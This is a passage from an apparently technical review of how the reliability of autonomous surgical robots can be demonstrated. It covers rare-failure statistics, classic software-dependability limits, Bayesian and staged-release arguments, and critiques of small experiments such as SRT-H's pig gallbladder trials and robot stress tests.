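The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the two rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The trial therefore needs roughly 15,600 operations in each group, or more than 31,000 in all. Rare failures require huge trials because information about safety comes almost entirely from the failures. Even with this many operations, we would expect only about 47 injuries with surgeons and 23 with the robot.

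A developer could skip the surgeons' group and compare the robot with the published rate for surgeons. If that rate were exactly 0.3%, a one-sided test with the same power would need about 4,100 robot operations. But published rates vary with the hospital, the period and whether bile leaks count, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in the benchmark could change the result.

Another option is to test only whether the robot is not much worse than surgeons, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study of self-driving cars, suggests that this could reduce the testing needed if the machine is expected to be better than people. Suppose hospitals would accept a robot rate up to 0.15 percentage points above the surgeons' 0.3%. If the robot's true rate is 0.15%, a one-sided test needs about 3,100 operations in each group. If its true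 rate is also 0.3%, the test needs about 16,400. A non-inferiority test therefore saves a lot of testing only if the robot is clearly better than surgeons.

### Errors over many steps

A robot that does each step of an operation well may still do the whole operation badly. If the clipping and cutting takes 17 steps and the robot has an independent 99% chance of success at each one, it will complete all of them in about 84% of operations (0.99¹⁷). To succeed in 99% of operations, it would have to succeed at each step about 99.94% of the time.

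Errors at different steps may not be independent. If they cluster in a few difficult patients, more of the other patients have none, and the overall success rate can be anywhere up to 99% for the same success rate per step. A developer who reports only the rate per step leaves out the overall success rate, which is what a patient wants to know.

The sum also changes if the robot can recover from its errors. Let f be the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors that the robot notices and corrects. It then gets through k steps with probability

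(1 − f × (1 − r))ᵏ

If the error rate per step, f, is 1% and a procedure has 17 steps, correcting half of the errors raises overall success from 84% to 92%, and correcting 94% of them raises it to 99%. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.06% would also raise success to 99%, but correcting errors may be much easier, because a robot that misses with a clip can often open the jaws and try again.

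Some errors, such as a cut through the wrong duct, are irreversible. If one error in ten is of this kind, overall success can't exceed 98.3%, even if the robot corrects all the others. The formula also assumes that corrections are harmless, but each one takes time and requires handling the tissue again. A second attempt may also fail for the same reason as the first, since smoke that hid the duct the first time is probably still hiding it.

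### Surprises that keep coming

A developer can't learn from a failure count how many kinds of situation a trial missed. The Good–Turing estimate uses the kinds seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next operation will be of a new kind. Suppose four kinds of case occur once each in 1,000 operations. If the records are shuffled, the last one is of a kind not found in the other 999 only if it is one of those four, so the chance is 4 in 1,000. The real next operation should have about the same chance of being a new kind.

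Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, argues that fixing the common surprises may not help much. In a heavy-tailed world, a large share of surprises comes from many kinds that are each very rare. The developer fixes each kind after seeing it, but the next surprise is usually of another kind. Two invented worlds show how much this matters. In both, 1% of operations bring a surprise at first.

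| | Ten kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each kind in one operation | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Surprises in 10,000 operations | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 100 |
| Good–Turing estimate for the next operation | 0% | 1% |
| Surprise rate after fixing every kind seen | Less than 1 in a million | Still almost 1% |

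Someone who counted only the surprises couldn't tell these worlds apart, even though testing and fixing solves the problem in the first and achieves almost nothing in the second.

Data from ordinary software somewhat resemble the second world. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe tests of a command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault after it caused a failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of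 running.

Koopman's argument is strongest if a robot fails whenever it encounters something new. A learned policy may handle a new kind of case because it resembles earlier ones, and a robot can stop and call the surgeon without identifying what is new. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next case is of a new kind, which may be well above the chance of harm. The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts its cases, since with fine enough categories every patient is new. It is hard to say how heavy the tail is in gallbladder surgery. Difficulty grades from 1 to 4, like those Wong and colleagues collected, don't show how many kinds of case occurred only once.

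### The classic limits

Engineers had these problems with aircraft software long before anyone built an autonomous surgical robot. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Seeing a single failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure is too few for a firm estimate.

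Finding and fixing bugs doesn't get around this. Butler and Finelli took failure data from six programs and extrapolated each trend to the point where the program would be reliable enough. One program would need 23 bugs removed, and finding the last one alone would take an expected 340,000 years.

They also considered having three teams write the program separately and taking a majority vote of the three versions' outputs. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which they cite, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an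 input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. The same would apply to a rule that the surgeon and the robot must each count two structures. If scar tissue hides a third structure from one of them, it probably hides it from the other.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a failure-free period says about the future. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior (how likely each failure rate seems before the test) and updates it with the results. For an observer who begins with no idea of the failure rate, the chance of lasting a further time t after a failure-free time t₀ is

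t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an observer starts out knowing nothing about a system's reliability and sees 1,000 operations without failure, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failure is only one half. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure. They conclude that confidence in extremely high reliability has to come mostly from strong beliefs held before testing, which are hard to justify. A developer's good record adds little, because under a similar assumption of ignorance, five successes in five earlier projects make the chance of a sixth only 6 in 7.

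Kalra and Paddock applied similar arithmetic to cars. Their benchmark was American drivers in 2013, with 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries | Miles for crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if nothing goes wrong in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
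| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, demonstrating the difference would take 215 billion miles. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume the human rate is known exactly.

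In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Jones (2025) objects to the assumption of 100 cars. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His calculation is right, and driverless taxi fleets have grown well past 100 cars. But a fleet of 100,000 would probably already be carrying the public, and Kalra and Paddock were asking what developers can prove before release. Strigini, whose message Jones was answering, thinks Kalra and Paddock's conclusion holds if the only evidence is distance driven without accidents.

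Surgical robots need far fewer test cases than aircraft software because the human benchmark in surgery is a few injuries per thousand operations, whereas the aviation limit is one failure per billion flights. Six thousand clean gallbladder operations would be at most 2% of those done in the United States in a year. Littlewood and Strigini mention that people fail so often in surgery that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. The classic papers therefore don't show that testing a surgical robot is impossible, at least for common operations. The harder problem is that each test operation involves a patient, whereas aircraft software can run for years on a bench without hurting anyone.

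### Ways to need fewer trials

**Prior evidence.** Developers usually know something about a machine before they test it on the public. Ordinary Bayesian methods can use this knowledge, but they require a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I'm 90% confident that the failure rate is at or below the design goal", and the method uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that statement.

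For a test with no failures, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show that the worst prior allows just two possibilities. Either the failure rate equals the goal ε, with the assessor's confidence θ, or it is barely above the limit p that the developer wants to prove. After n clean trials, confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

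θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

To support the claim that a car causes no more deaths than human drivers do, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than people needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

The same formula works for the limit of 5 duct injuries in 10,000. Suppose the design goal is ten times better, at 5 in 100,000.

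| Confidence before testing that the robot meets the goal | Clean operations needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | About 1,700 |
| 50% | About 6,500 |
| 10% | About 11,400 |

The saving depends on what justifies the starting confidence of 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety monitor that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings a car to a stop. A surgical robot could have a monitor too, but to keep the blades away from the common bile duct, the monitor must first recognise the duct in a camera image. That would probably require learned software, which nobody can verify by conventional means, so a starting confidence of 90% would be hard to defend.

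The saving in miles can also disappear once failures occur. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, after 43 deaths, the conservative method, even with 90% starting confidence, needs about 79 billion miles to support a claim that the classical method can support with 5 billion.

The records also have to distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that if the log records failures without their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. A surgical robot's log would have to separate needless stops from missed dangers.

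Developers can also count events that happen more often than harm, such as near misses. In Kalra and Paddock's table, testing for crashes takes less than a hundredth of the miles that testing for deaths does. In surgery, suppose that one near miss in 100 leads to a duct injury. An injury rate of 5 in 10,000 would then correspond to near misses in 5% of operations, or about 20 in 400 operations.

Estimating injury rates from near misses assumes that the ratio between the two is known and stays the same, but it may differ between robots and surgeons. A surgeon about to clip the wrong duct often notices at the last moment, while a robot that misreads the anatomy may injure the patient with few near misses beforehand. Developers would have to observe injuries to learn the robot's ratio, which is what they had hoped to avoid.

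Developers of self-driving cars have a similar measure, disengagements, which are the times a human driver takes over from the machine. Zhao and colleagues think the trend in disengagements is useful for planning tests but should not be the basis for safety claims. Disengagements could fall because the car drives better, or because its drivers have come to trust it and intervene less.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how staged release works for aircraft. Flight tests before certification might include 1,000 flights, too few to support confidence in all of the hundred million or more that an aircraft type may make over its life. But the regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

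By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a robot that has completed 1,000 operations without a failure has a 1,000/1,100, or 91%, chance of getting through a first stage of 100 more. If it does, its chance of getting through the next 100 is slightly better. But its chance of getting through ten such stages without a failure is still one half, the same as if the hospital had released it for all 1,000 operations at once. Staging limits how many patients are exposed before a bad robot is found out, but it doesn't make the robot safer. A robot that injures 0.3% of patients would cause about 30 injuries in a release of 10,000 operations, but probably none or one in a first stage of 100.

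A staged release works only if hospitals detect injuries before the next stage begins and someone is willing to stop the release. Duct injuries can take more than 30 days to appear, so the stages couldn't follow each other quickly. The later patients must also resemble the earlier ones. If surgeons choose easy patients for the first stage, a clean record is weak evidence that the next stage will be safe. Kalra and Paddock also recommend pilot studies and rules designed to change as evidence comes in, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. The first patients should know that they would still take more of the risk.

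### Why an update weakens earlier evidence

A record of running without failure applies only to the version of the software that produced it. Any change to the program, even one meant to fix a fault, may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the program. They cite large systems that engineers had fixed so many times that the next fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

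Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old version's driving record counts as evidence that a new version is safe. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the 69 million that the old version needed because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met its design goal. The assessor has no such separate confidence in the new version, only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one.

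Moving unchanged software to new conditions also weakens the evidence that it is safe. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer in the same city. In their numerical example, an assessor who is 90% confident that the new season is no more dangerous can count 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season as only about 120 from the new one. Adding more old scenarios helps less and less. A surgical robot that moves to a hospital with sicker patients would be in a worse position, because nobody could claim that the new conditions are no more dangerous.

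Learned policies make the problem harder because retraining may change how the robot responds to any image, whereas a programmer who corrects one line of ordinary code can often tell which functions the change affects. The developer can run the new policy on recordings of old operations and check which movements it would choose. But once it chooses a movement that differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next.

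Frequent updates would also require more testing. If a developer retrained the robot every month and needed 6,000 clean operations to support each version from scratch, it would need 72,000 a year, or between a tenth and a quarter of all gallbladder removals in the United States. Advance authorisation from the FDA can spare the developer new submissions, but it doesn't provide the operations needed to test each version. A developer could instead update rarely, or keep a simple monitor unchanged while the learned policy changes, so that the monitor's record carries over. That record would still lose some of its value, because a new policy may make mistakes that the monitor hasn't been tested on.

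## Experiments with autonomous surgical robots on tissue and live animals

Researchers test surgical robots on phantoms (artificial organs, usually made of silicone or gel), tissue from dead animals, or live animals before using them on patients. Ex vivo experiments use tissue removed from the body, so there is no blood flow, breathing or patient to harm. The experiments so far have been small, and the significance of a result like eight successes out of eight also depends on how difficult the specimens were and how much a person helped.

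### Suturing bowel along a fixed plan

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two ends of bowel together, which surgeons call an anastomosis. This is hard to automate because bowel is soft and shifts under the needle, and a badly placed stitch can leave a leak. In 2016, Shademan and colleagues described STAR suturing under human supervision. In 2022, Saeidi and colleagues reported that STAR had sutured bowel in a live pig through keyhole incisions.

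According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*, the 2022 version of STAR needed specially marked tissue and a highly controlled setting, and followed a rigid plan. Axel Krieger, whose group built it, compared this to teaching a robot to drive along a carefully mapped route.

*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review, concludes that early robots of this kind could match or beat experts on precision and consistency. A machine that follows a fixed plan should be good at both. But the markers already showed where the bowel was, and the plan specified what to do with it, so the experiments provide little evidence about cases where the plan turns out to be wrong.

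### Learning to clip and cut

Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins University later worked on SRT-H, the robot that succeeded in all eight of its operations on pig gallbladders. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robot learned from demonstrations instead of following a fixed plan.

SRT-H consists of two learned policies. At each step, the high-level policy produces a task instruction and a corrective instruction, both in words, and a flag that determines which of the two to use. The low-level policy receives only the chosen instruction and turns it into movements of the robot's arms. For example, when the robot is about to grasp the gallbladder and the gripper is in a good position, the flag is off and the low-level policy receives the instruction to grasp. If the gripper has drifted too far away, the high-level policy turns the flag on and sends a correction such as "move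 the left gripper closer to me". Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a surgeon can also give them by voice.

The team recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some, the operator guided the robot through the task normally. In others, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then demonstrated how to recover and finish the task. The team trained the policies with the flag off for the normal demonstrations and on for the recoveries.

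A public dataset, *ImitateCholec*, closely resembles this collection and may be the same one. It contains over 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders, lasts about 20 hours in total, and divides clipping and cutting into 17 tasks. That averages about four seconds per demonstration and more than 500 demonstrations per gallbladder. A policy trained on this dataset would learn from many movements but only 34 anatomies. If 1% of pigs had a stray duct, there would be a 71% chance that none of the 34 had one.

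The team then tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data, and it completed the clipping and cutting on all of them. People gave it routine help but didn't steer it or correct its movements. The experiment didn't include dissecting the tissue to expose the duct and artery, or peeling the gallbladder off the liver. Surgeons identify the anatomy during dissection, and misidentifying it is the main cause of bile duct injuries.

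Kim and colleagues also dyed the tissue red to simulate blood. SRT-H had not trained on tissue that looked like this, but it still performed well. The trade publication DOTmed reports that it also coped with changes in its starting position. A policy that had only memorised a sequence of movements would probably fail these tests. But dye only changes the colour of the tissue, while blood from a cut artery keeps flowing and can cover the duct.

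DOTmed also reports that the researchers considered the results on par with those of expert surgeons. That is plausible for this phase on these specimens. But an expert would probably also succeed eight times out of eight on pig gallbladders outside the body, so the comparison can't show whether the robot or the expert would do better on a difficult case. Krieger's claim that the new system is like a robot that can drive on "any road, in any condition" goes well beyond what eight successes can show. They are too few to rule out a 31% failure rate even on gallbladders like those in the test.

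### Which mistakes a robot can correct

Kim and colleagues designed SRT-H on the assumption that it would make mistakes. They argue that it is better to recover from small, non-critical errors than to try to eliminate every possible error. Their videos show the robot correcting itself after three errors. In one case, the clip applier moves to clip both tubes at once, and the high-level policy corrects it to clip only one. In another, the clip applier overshoots the target. In the third, a grasper misses the gallbladder.

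The team ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time, to find out which parts of the design mattered. One version had no corrective instructions, another had no wrist cameras, and a third skipped a training stage that fine-tunes the high-level policy's instructions while the robot is running. The fourth replaced the two levels with a single policy that went directly from images to movements. The team compared the versions on success, speed and recovery, and concluded that the two-level design improved recovery.

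Another review, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, reports a similar advantage on SurgicAI, a platform for training surgical policies. Systems that divided a long task among several policies completed it more than half the time, while single policies failed. But a divided system could still make a serious error if its high-level policy mistook the common bile duct for the cystic duct, because the low-level policy could carry out the wrong instruction without any fault of execution.

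Failures were also useful as training data for a motorised endoscope, a thin flexible tube with a camera. In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent revise the endoscope's policy after each round of physical trials, with people authorising every run. The task was to pass the tip through a 10 mm opening in a silicone phantom. The first four versions succeeded in 2, 8, 14 and 17 of 21 attempts. From the third version on, the agent also used failed attempts to teach the policy when to stop advancing. A separate line of policies that learned only from successes never succeeded in more than 3 of 21 attempts. Ng and colleagues warn that the two lines also had different instructions and starting material, so the use of failed attempts may not explain the whole gap.

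Robots cannot detect some surgical mistakes as they happen. In a partial nephrectomy, surgeons remove a kidney tumour and a margin of healthy tissue around it, but keep the rest of the kidney. If they cut into the tumour by accident, they may not find out until a pathologist examines the specimen hours or days later. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot designed to avoid such errors on the first attempt. Before each cut, the robot captures the visible surface with a depth camera, estimates the shape of the hidden tumour and updates its plan, which a person checks.

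Kilmer and colleagues tested the robot on hydrogel kidneys modelled on patients' scans. It removed eight tumours in a row, making 77 cuts without cutting into any of them. It aimed for a margin of 6 mm and was off by 1.6 mm on average. Surgeons leave tumour at the edge of the cut in 5.5% of operations, according to a figure that Kilmer and colleagues cite. A robot that did so equally often would have a 64% chance of completing eight operations without an error, so the result doesn't show that the robot is better than surgeons. The test also simulated open surgery, with the kidney already freed from the surrounding organs.

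### Live animals

Live tissue moves and bleeds, so a policy that works on dead tissue may fail in an animal. Before 2026, Long and colleagues used policies trained in simulation to hold tissue aside, pick up gauze and place clips in a live animal. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, used a learned policy to remove the appendix from live rabbits, including the final cut by electrosurgery, which heats tissue by passing a high-frequency current through it.

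The team attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four rabbits, about 135 minutes in all. It then tested the policy once on each of four other rabbits, all on the same day. The surgeon placed the instruments, checked their position against the demonstrations and handed over control. During the operation, the surgeon pressed a key to signal the current phase to the policy and could take back control at any moment.

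The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, in 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over the robot's left arm in an awkward position, and a joint safety limit stopped the robot before the policy could act. The surgeon finished by hand. All four animals were alive a week later, with no gross abnormality.

Yee and colleagues attribute the one failure in four attempts to the controller rather than the policy. That distinction helps engineers, but a patient needs the whole system to work. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate from 19% to 99%.

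The policy could make the right movements, but it also relied on the surgeon's keypresses to indicate how far the operation had got. The team had built software to recognise the phase from the camera image, but in the live rabbits it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as guessing among the four phases would. In an earlier simulation, a version of this software had cut the share of attempts that reached the tissue and closed the instrument on it from 81% to 25%.

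The simulation also showed that a policy can do well on recordings and still be dangerous. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs. As they let training change more of the network that processes the images, the policy predicted the surgeon's recorded movements more accurately, but the share of attempts in which it strained dangerously against the entry point in the body rose from 6% to 69%. Ng and colleagues' first policy for inserting the endoscope also looked sound on recorded data, but on the physical robot it lunged forward within a fraction of a second. They stopped testing it after 16 emergency stops in 16 attempts. Recordings can miss such failures because a running policy gets into situations that the recordings don't contain.

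Yee and colleagues also tested whether training a policy on dead rabbits first helps it on live animals. When they used all the demonstrations from live animals, the earlier training on dead tissue made almost no difference, and they conclude that a policy for live tissue has to learn from live tissue. If they are right, SRT-H's 18,000 demonstrations might be of limited use for a living patient. However, the question is still open, because they measured the benefit on recordings, and their simulation had shown that results on recordings are a poor guide to how a policy behaves.

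In 2026, humanoid robots also removed gallbladders from live pigs. But surgeons controlled these robots remotely throughout, so the operations aren't evidence about autonomy.

### How much of the work people did

People can make a robot look more reliable by compensating for its errors. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, studied a task usually done by a surgical assistant, who grasps the trailing thread after each stitch and keeps it taut while the surgeon places the next one. The team trained four policies on 160 demonstrations, using a silicone pad in place of skin. Each policy then made 20 attempts to grasp a stationary thread without help, and success rates ranged from 50 to 75%. The usual error was misjudging the distance to the thread.

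The best of the four, a general-purpose robot policy called π0, then worked with a surgeon stitching the silicone. It handled 23 of 25 stitches correctly (92%), compared with 75% on the test without help. Wang and colleagues explain that the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as surgeons do with human assistants. This seems a fair way to test an assistant, but the 92% measures the combined performance of the surgeon and robot.

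The robot completed only three of the five rounds of five stitches each, about what one would expect if each stitch independently had a 92% chance of success. In the other two, it missed the thread so badly on the last stitch that the surgeon would have had to put down an instrument to correct it.

Few of these studies had people do the same task for comparison, but Ng and colleagues did. They tested their final endoscope policy on six windpipes from slaughtered pigs, without adapting it to them. On the last three windpipes, the policy reached the far end in 16 of 21 attempts (76%). An experienced operator and a novice, steering the same endoscope by remote control, each succeeded in all 21 attempts. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison included only one operator of each kind and three windpipes. But the novice's perfect score suggests that the task was easy for a person,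 so the policy's success rate was far from matching a practitioner's.

*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* uses another good design. The same surgeon performs simulated gallbladder operations on a phantom with the autonomous assistant and with human assistants at three levels of skill, so differences in the results can't come from one surgeon being better than another.

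### Which departures from the ordinary case have been tested

These experiments mostly varied what the robot saw and where it started. The table compares these variations with the problems that make gallbladder surgery difficult.

| Departure | What the experiments did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue colour | Kim and colleagues used red dye to simulate blood | SRT-H still performed well |
| Background | Wang and colleagues removed the surgical drape, exposing a cluttered table | Success fell from 75% to 50% for the best policy, and from 65% to 10% for another |
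| Lighting, opening or endoscope | Ng and colleagues changed each in turn, on a phantom | Successes fell from 17 of 21 to between 13 and 15 |
| Starting position | The SRT-H team changed it; in two rabbits, it was partly outside the range of Yee and colleagues' demonstrations | SRT-H coped, and the policy completed both rabbit operations |
| Variant anatomy | Only the natural differences between a few specimens | Unknown for stray ducts or double arteries |
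| Active bleeding | Nobody caused it deliberately | Unknown |
| Inflammation | None | Unknown |
| Scarring | None | Unknown |

Some policies failed after changes that a surgeon would hardly notice. Removing the drape left the thread and silicone unchanged, but one of Wang and colleagues' policies then made no coherent attempt at the task in 90% of trials. Performance fell less for the two policies built on models pretrained on large collections of images and text. Broader training therefore seems to help policies cope with changes in appearance, although each figure comes from only 20 attempts.

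Slightly more evidence on bleeding comes from outside these experiments. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* mentions policies that were trained with randomly varied fluids and then worked when blood was present. Working with blood present is still easier than treating a bleeding artery, which a surgeon has to find and close while the blood hides it.

The bottom rows of the table matter a lot in judging whether robots can handle the full range of gallbladder operations. Surgeons put 28% of these operations in the two hardest grades, mostly because of inflammation and scarring. Pigs and rabbits rarely provide such cases, because farmers send pigs to slaughter young and laboratories choose healthy animals. A human gallbladder may have been inflamed on and off for years before a surgeon removes it.

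Researchers could create some of these conditions. Kilmer and colleagues describe pigs that other scientists have genetically altered so that a tumour can be started at a chosen site. They also describe artificial tumours for live animals. Pumping fluid through the artery of a dead specimen could imitate bleeding. Scarring would probably be harder to reproduce, and researchers would first have to show that the imitation was as difficult as the real thing.

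### The critique of how researchers test surgical AI

The gaps in the table are part of a wider problem with how surgical AI is tested. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 common mistakes in testing AI that analyses surgical video, identified through a three-year effort to reach agreement among 92 experts. Operating differs from analysing video, but many of the mistakes also apply to robots because a learned policy has to interpret the same kind of images.

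Reinke and colleagues screened 46 papers from a leading conference in 2023. The typical dataset had only 22 test videos. In 80% of the papers, the researchers gave no context for their results, such as how well people perform, and only one paper included confidence intervals. A simpler screening of 89 papers from 2025 found no general improvement.

They then used existing datasets to measure how much these mistakes matter. One mistake is to treat frames from the same operation as if they came from different patients. When the team corrected for this, the confidence intervals became about twice as wide for software that outlines instruments, and up to 13 times as wide for software that recognises surgical actions. The robot experiments could mislead in the same way. Ng and colleagues made 21 attempts with their policy on the last three windpipes, but rightly count these as three specimens,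 since seven attempts on one windpipe give little indication of how the policy would perform on the next animal's.

Average scores also hid failures. Reinke and colleagues scored programs' outlines of instruments from 0 to 1 by how well they overlapped with a person's outlines. The typical score was 0.34 lower in images where instruments crossed than in the whole set. Smoke and movement caused smaller drops. Other reasonable ways of combining the same scores usually changed which program ranked first.

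Software that scores well may also fail to help patients. Reinke and colleagues cite a program for spotting polyps in the bowel that had done well on detection measures. In a randomised trial in ordinary clinics, it did not increase detection of clinically important growths, and it led to more irrelevant findings and longer procedures.

The experts agreed on 124 recommendations, several of which together describe how to test whether a system can handle the range of situations it will face. Before testing, developers should list how patients, surgeons, equipment and hospitals vary in the intended use. They should also decide what performance is good enough and which failures would rule out use regardless of average performance. If they want to claim that a system can handle a certain kind of variation, they should exclude that variation from training and test it separately. They should limit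 their conclusions to the conditions they tested.

A test plan for a robot like SRT-H might include separate tests on gallbladders with bleeding, inflammation, scarring and variant anatomy. Showing a failure rate below 5% in one of these groups takes 59 operations without a failure, so all four would take 236. That is many more than the eight in the SRT-H test, but far fewer than the thousands needed to compare the robot's rate of rare injuries with that of surgeons. These tests still wouldn't cover combinations, such as bleeding in a scarred gallbladder, which surgeons also have to handle.

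It would be unfair to expect a first experiment to follow every recommendation, and Reinke and colleagues accept that the recommendations matter more as a system approaches clinical use. Their evidence is also limited, since one person did the 2025 screening and expert agreement doesn't prove that a recommendation works. But the critics include researchers in the field, such as Krieger and Hongliang Ren, who worked on the endoscope policy. Ng and colleagues' study already follows some of the advice, with human operators for comparison and reviewers who checked the outcomes on video.

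### The comparison with surgical training

Researchers defend working on one step at a time by pointing out that surgeons learn this way. A trainee may learn to hold the camera, then clip a duct, and only later do a whole operation. On this view, SRT-H's clipping and cutting is a reasonable early stage, and nobody should expect it to handle a scarred gallbladder yet.

This is a good argument for studying clipping before dissection, since clipping is easier to study and a robot that did it reliably could be useful while a surgeon did the rest. It gives less reason to expect the later stages to follow. A trainee who learns to clip ducts already understands a great deal about bodies and tools, which helps when a case looks different from previous ones. The novice with the endoscope succeeded every time, while the policy, after four versions, still failed in about a quarter of its attempts on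 the last windpipes. Wang and colleagues' policies also needed about an hour of demonstrations to learn a single movement, and most did much worse once the background changed.

Trainees can tell a supervisor when they are unsure. A hospital can let a trainee clip a duct partly because the trainee is likely to stop if an unexpected third tube appears. Experiments so far have mainly measured whether the robot finishes the task on specimens where it should finish. To compare robots with trainees, researchers would also have to include specimens on which the robot should stop, and count how often it does.

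## Stress tests of robots on hardware and in simulation

In a stress test, researchers take a robot that succeeds under standard conditions, change one thing, such as the camera angle, and measure how much worse the robot does over many attempts. The surgical experiments included a few such changes, with about 20 attempts each. Researchers have tested general-purpose robot policies much more heavily. These policies handle household objects, so a failed attempt harms nobody, and computers can simulate thousands of attempts in a few hours.

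Most of these policies are vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and an instruction in words, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and output movements for a robot arm.

### Changing one thing at a time

Developers often report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and many policies succeed in over 90% of attempts. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to see. A policy could therefore score well by repeating memorised movements.

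Several groups have built harder versions of LIBERO and tested other developers' publicly released policies on them. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven factors, one at a time, to make 10,030 variants of the tasks. Under standard conditions, the policy π0 succeeded in 94.2% of attempts and a version of another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, in 97.6%. The table shows both policies' success rates on the variants, and OpenVLA-OFT's after extra training on varied scenes.

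| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Layout of objects | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| All variants | 53.6% | 67.9% | 79.5% |

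Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest were large, such as moving the camera up to twice as far away. A policy trained on images from one camera position is also unlikely to learn to handle other views, so the camera results may reflect narrow training more than a limit of the method. A factory could avoid the problem by bolting its camera in place. In keyhole surgery, however, an assistant moves the camera throughout the operation, and the robot has to start from wherever the surgeon leaves its arms. An awkward starting position ended one of the four rabbit operations.

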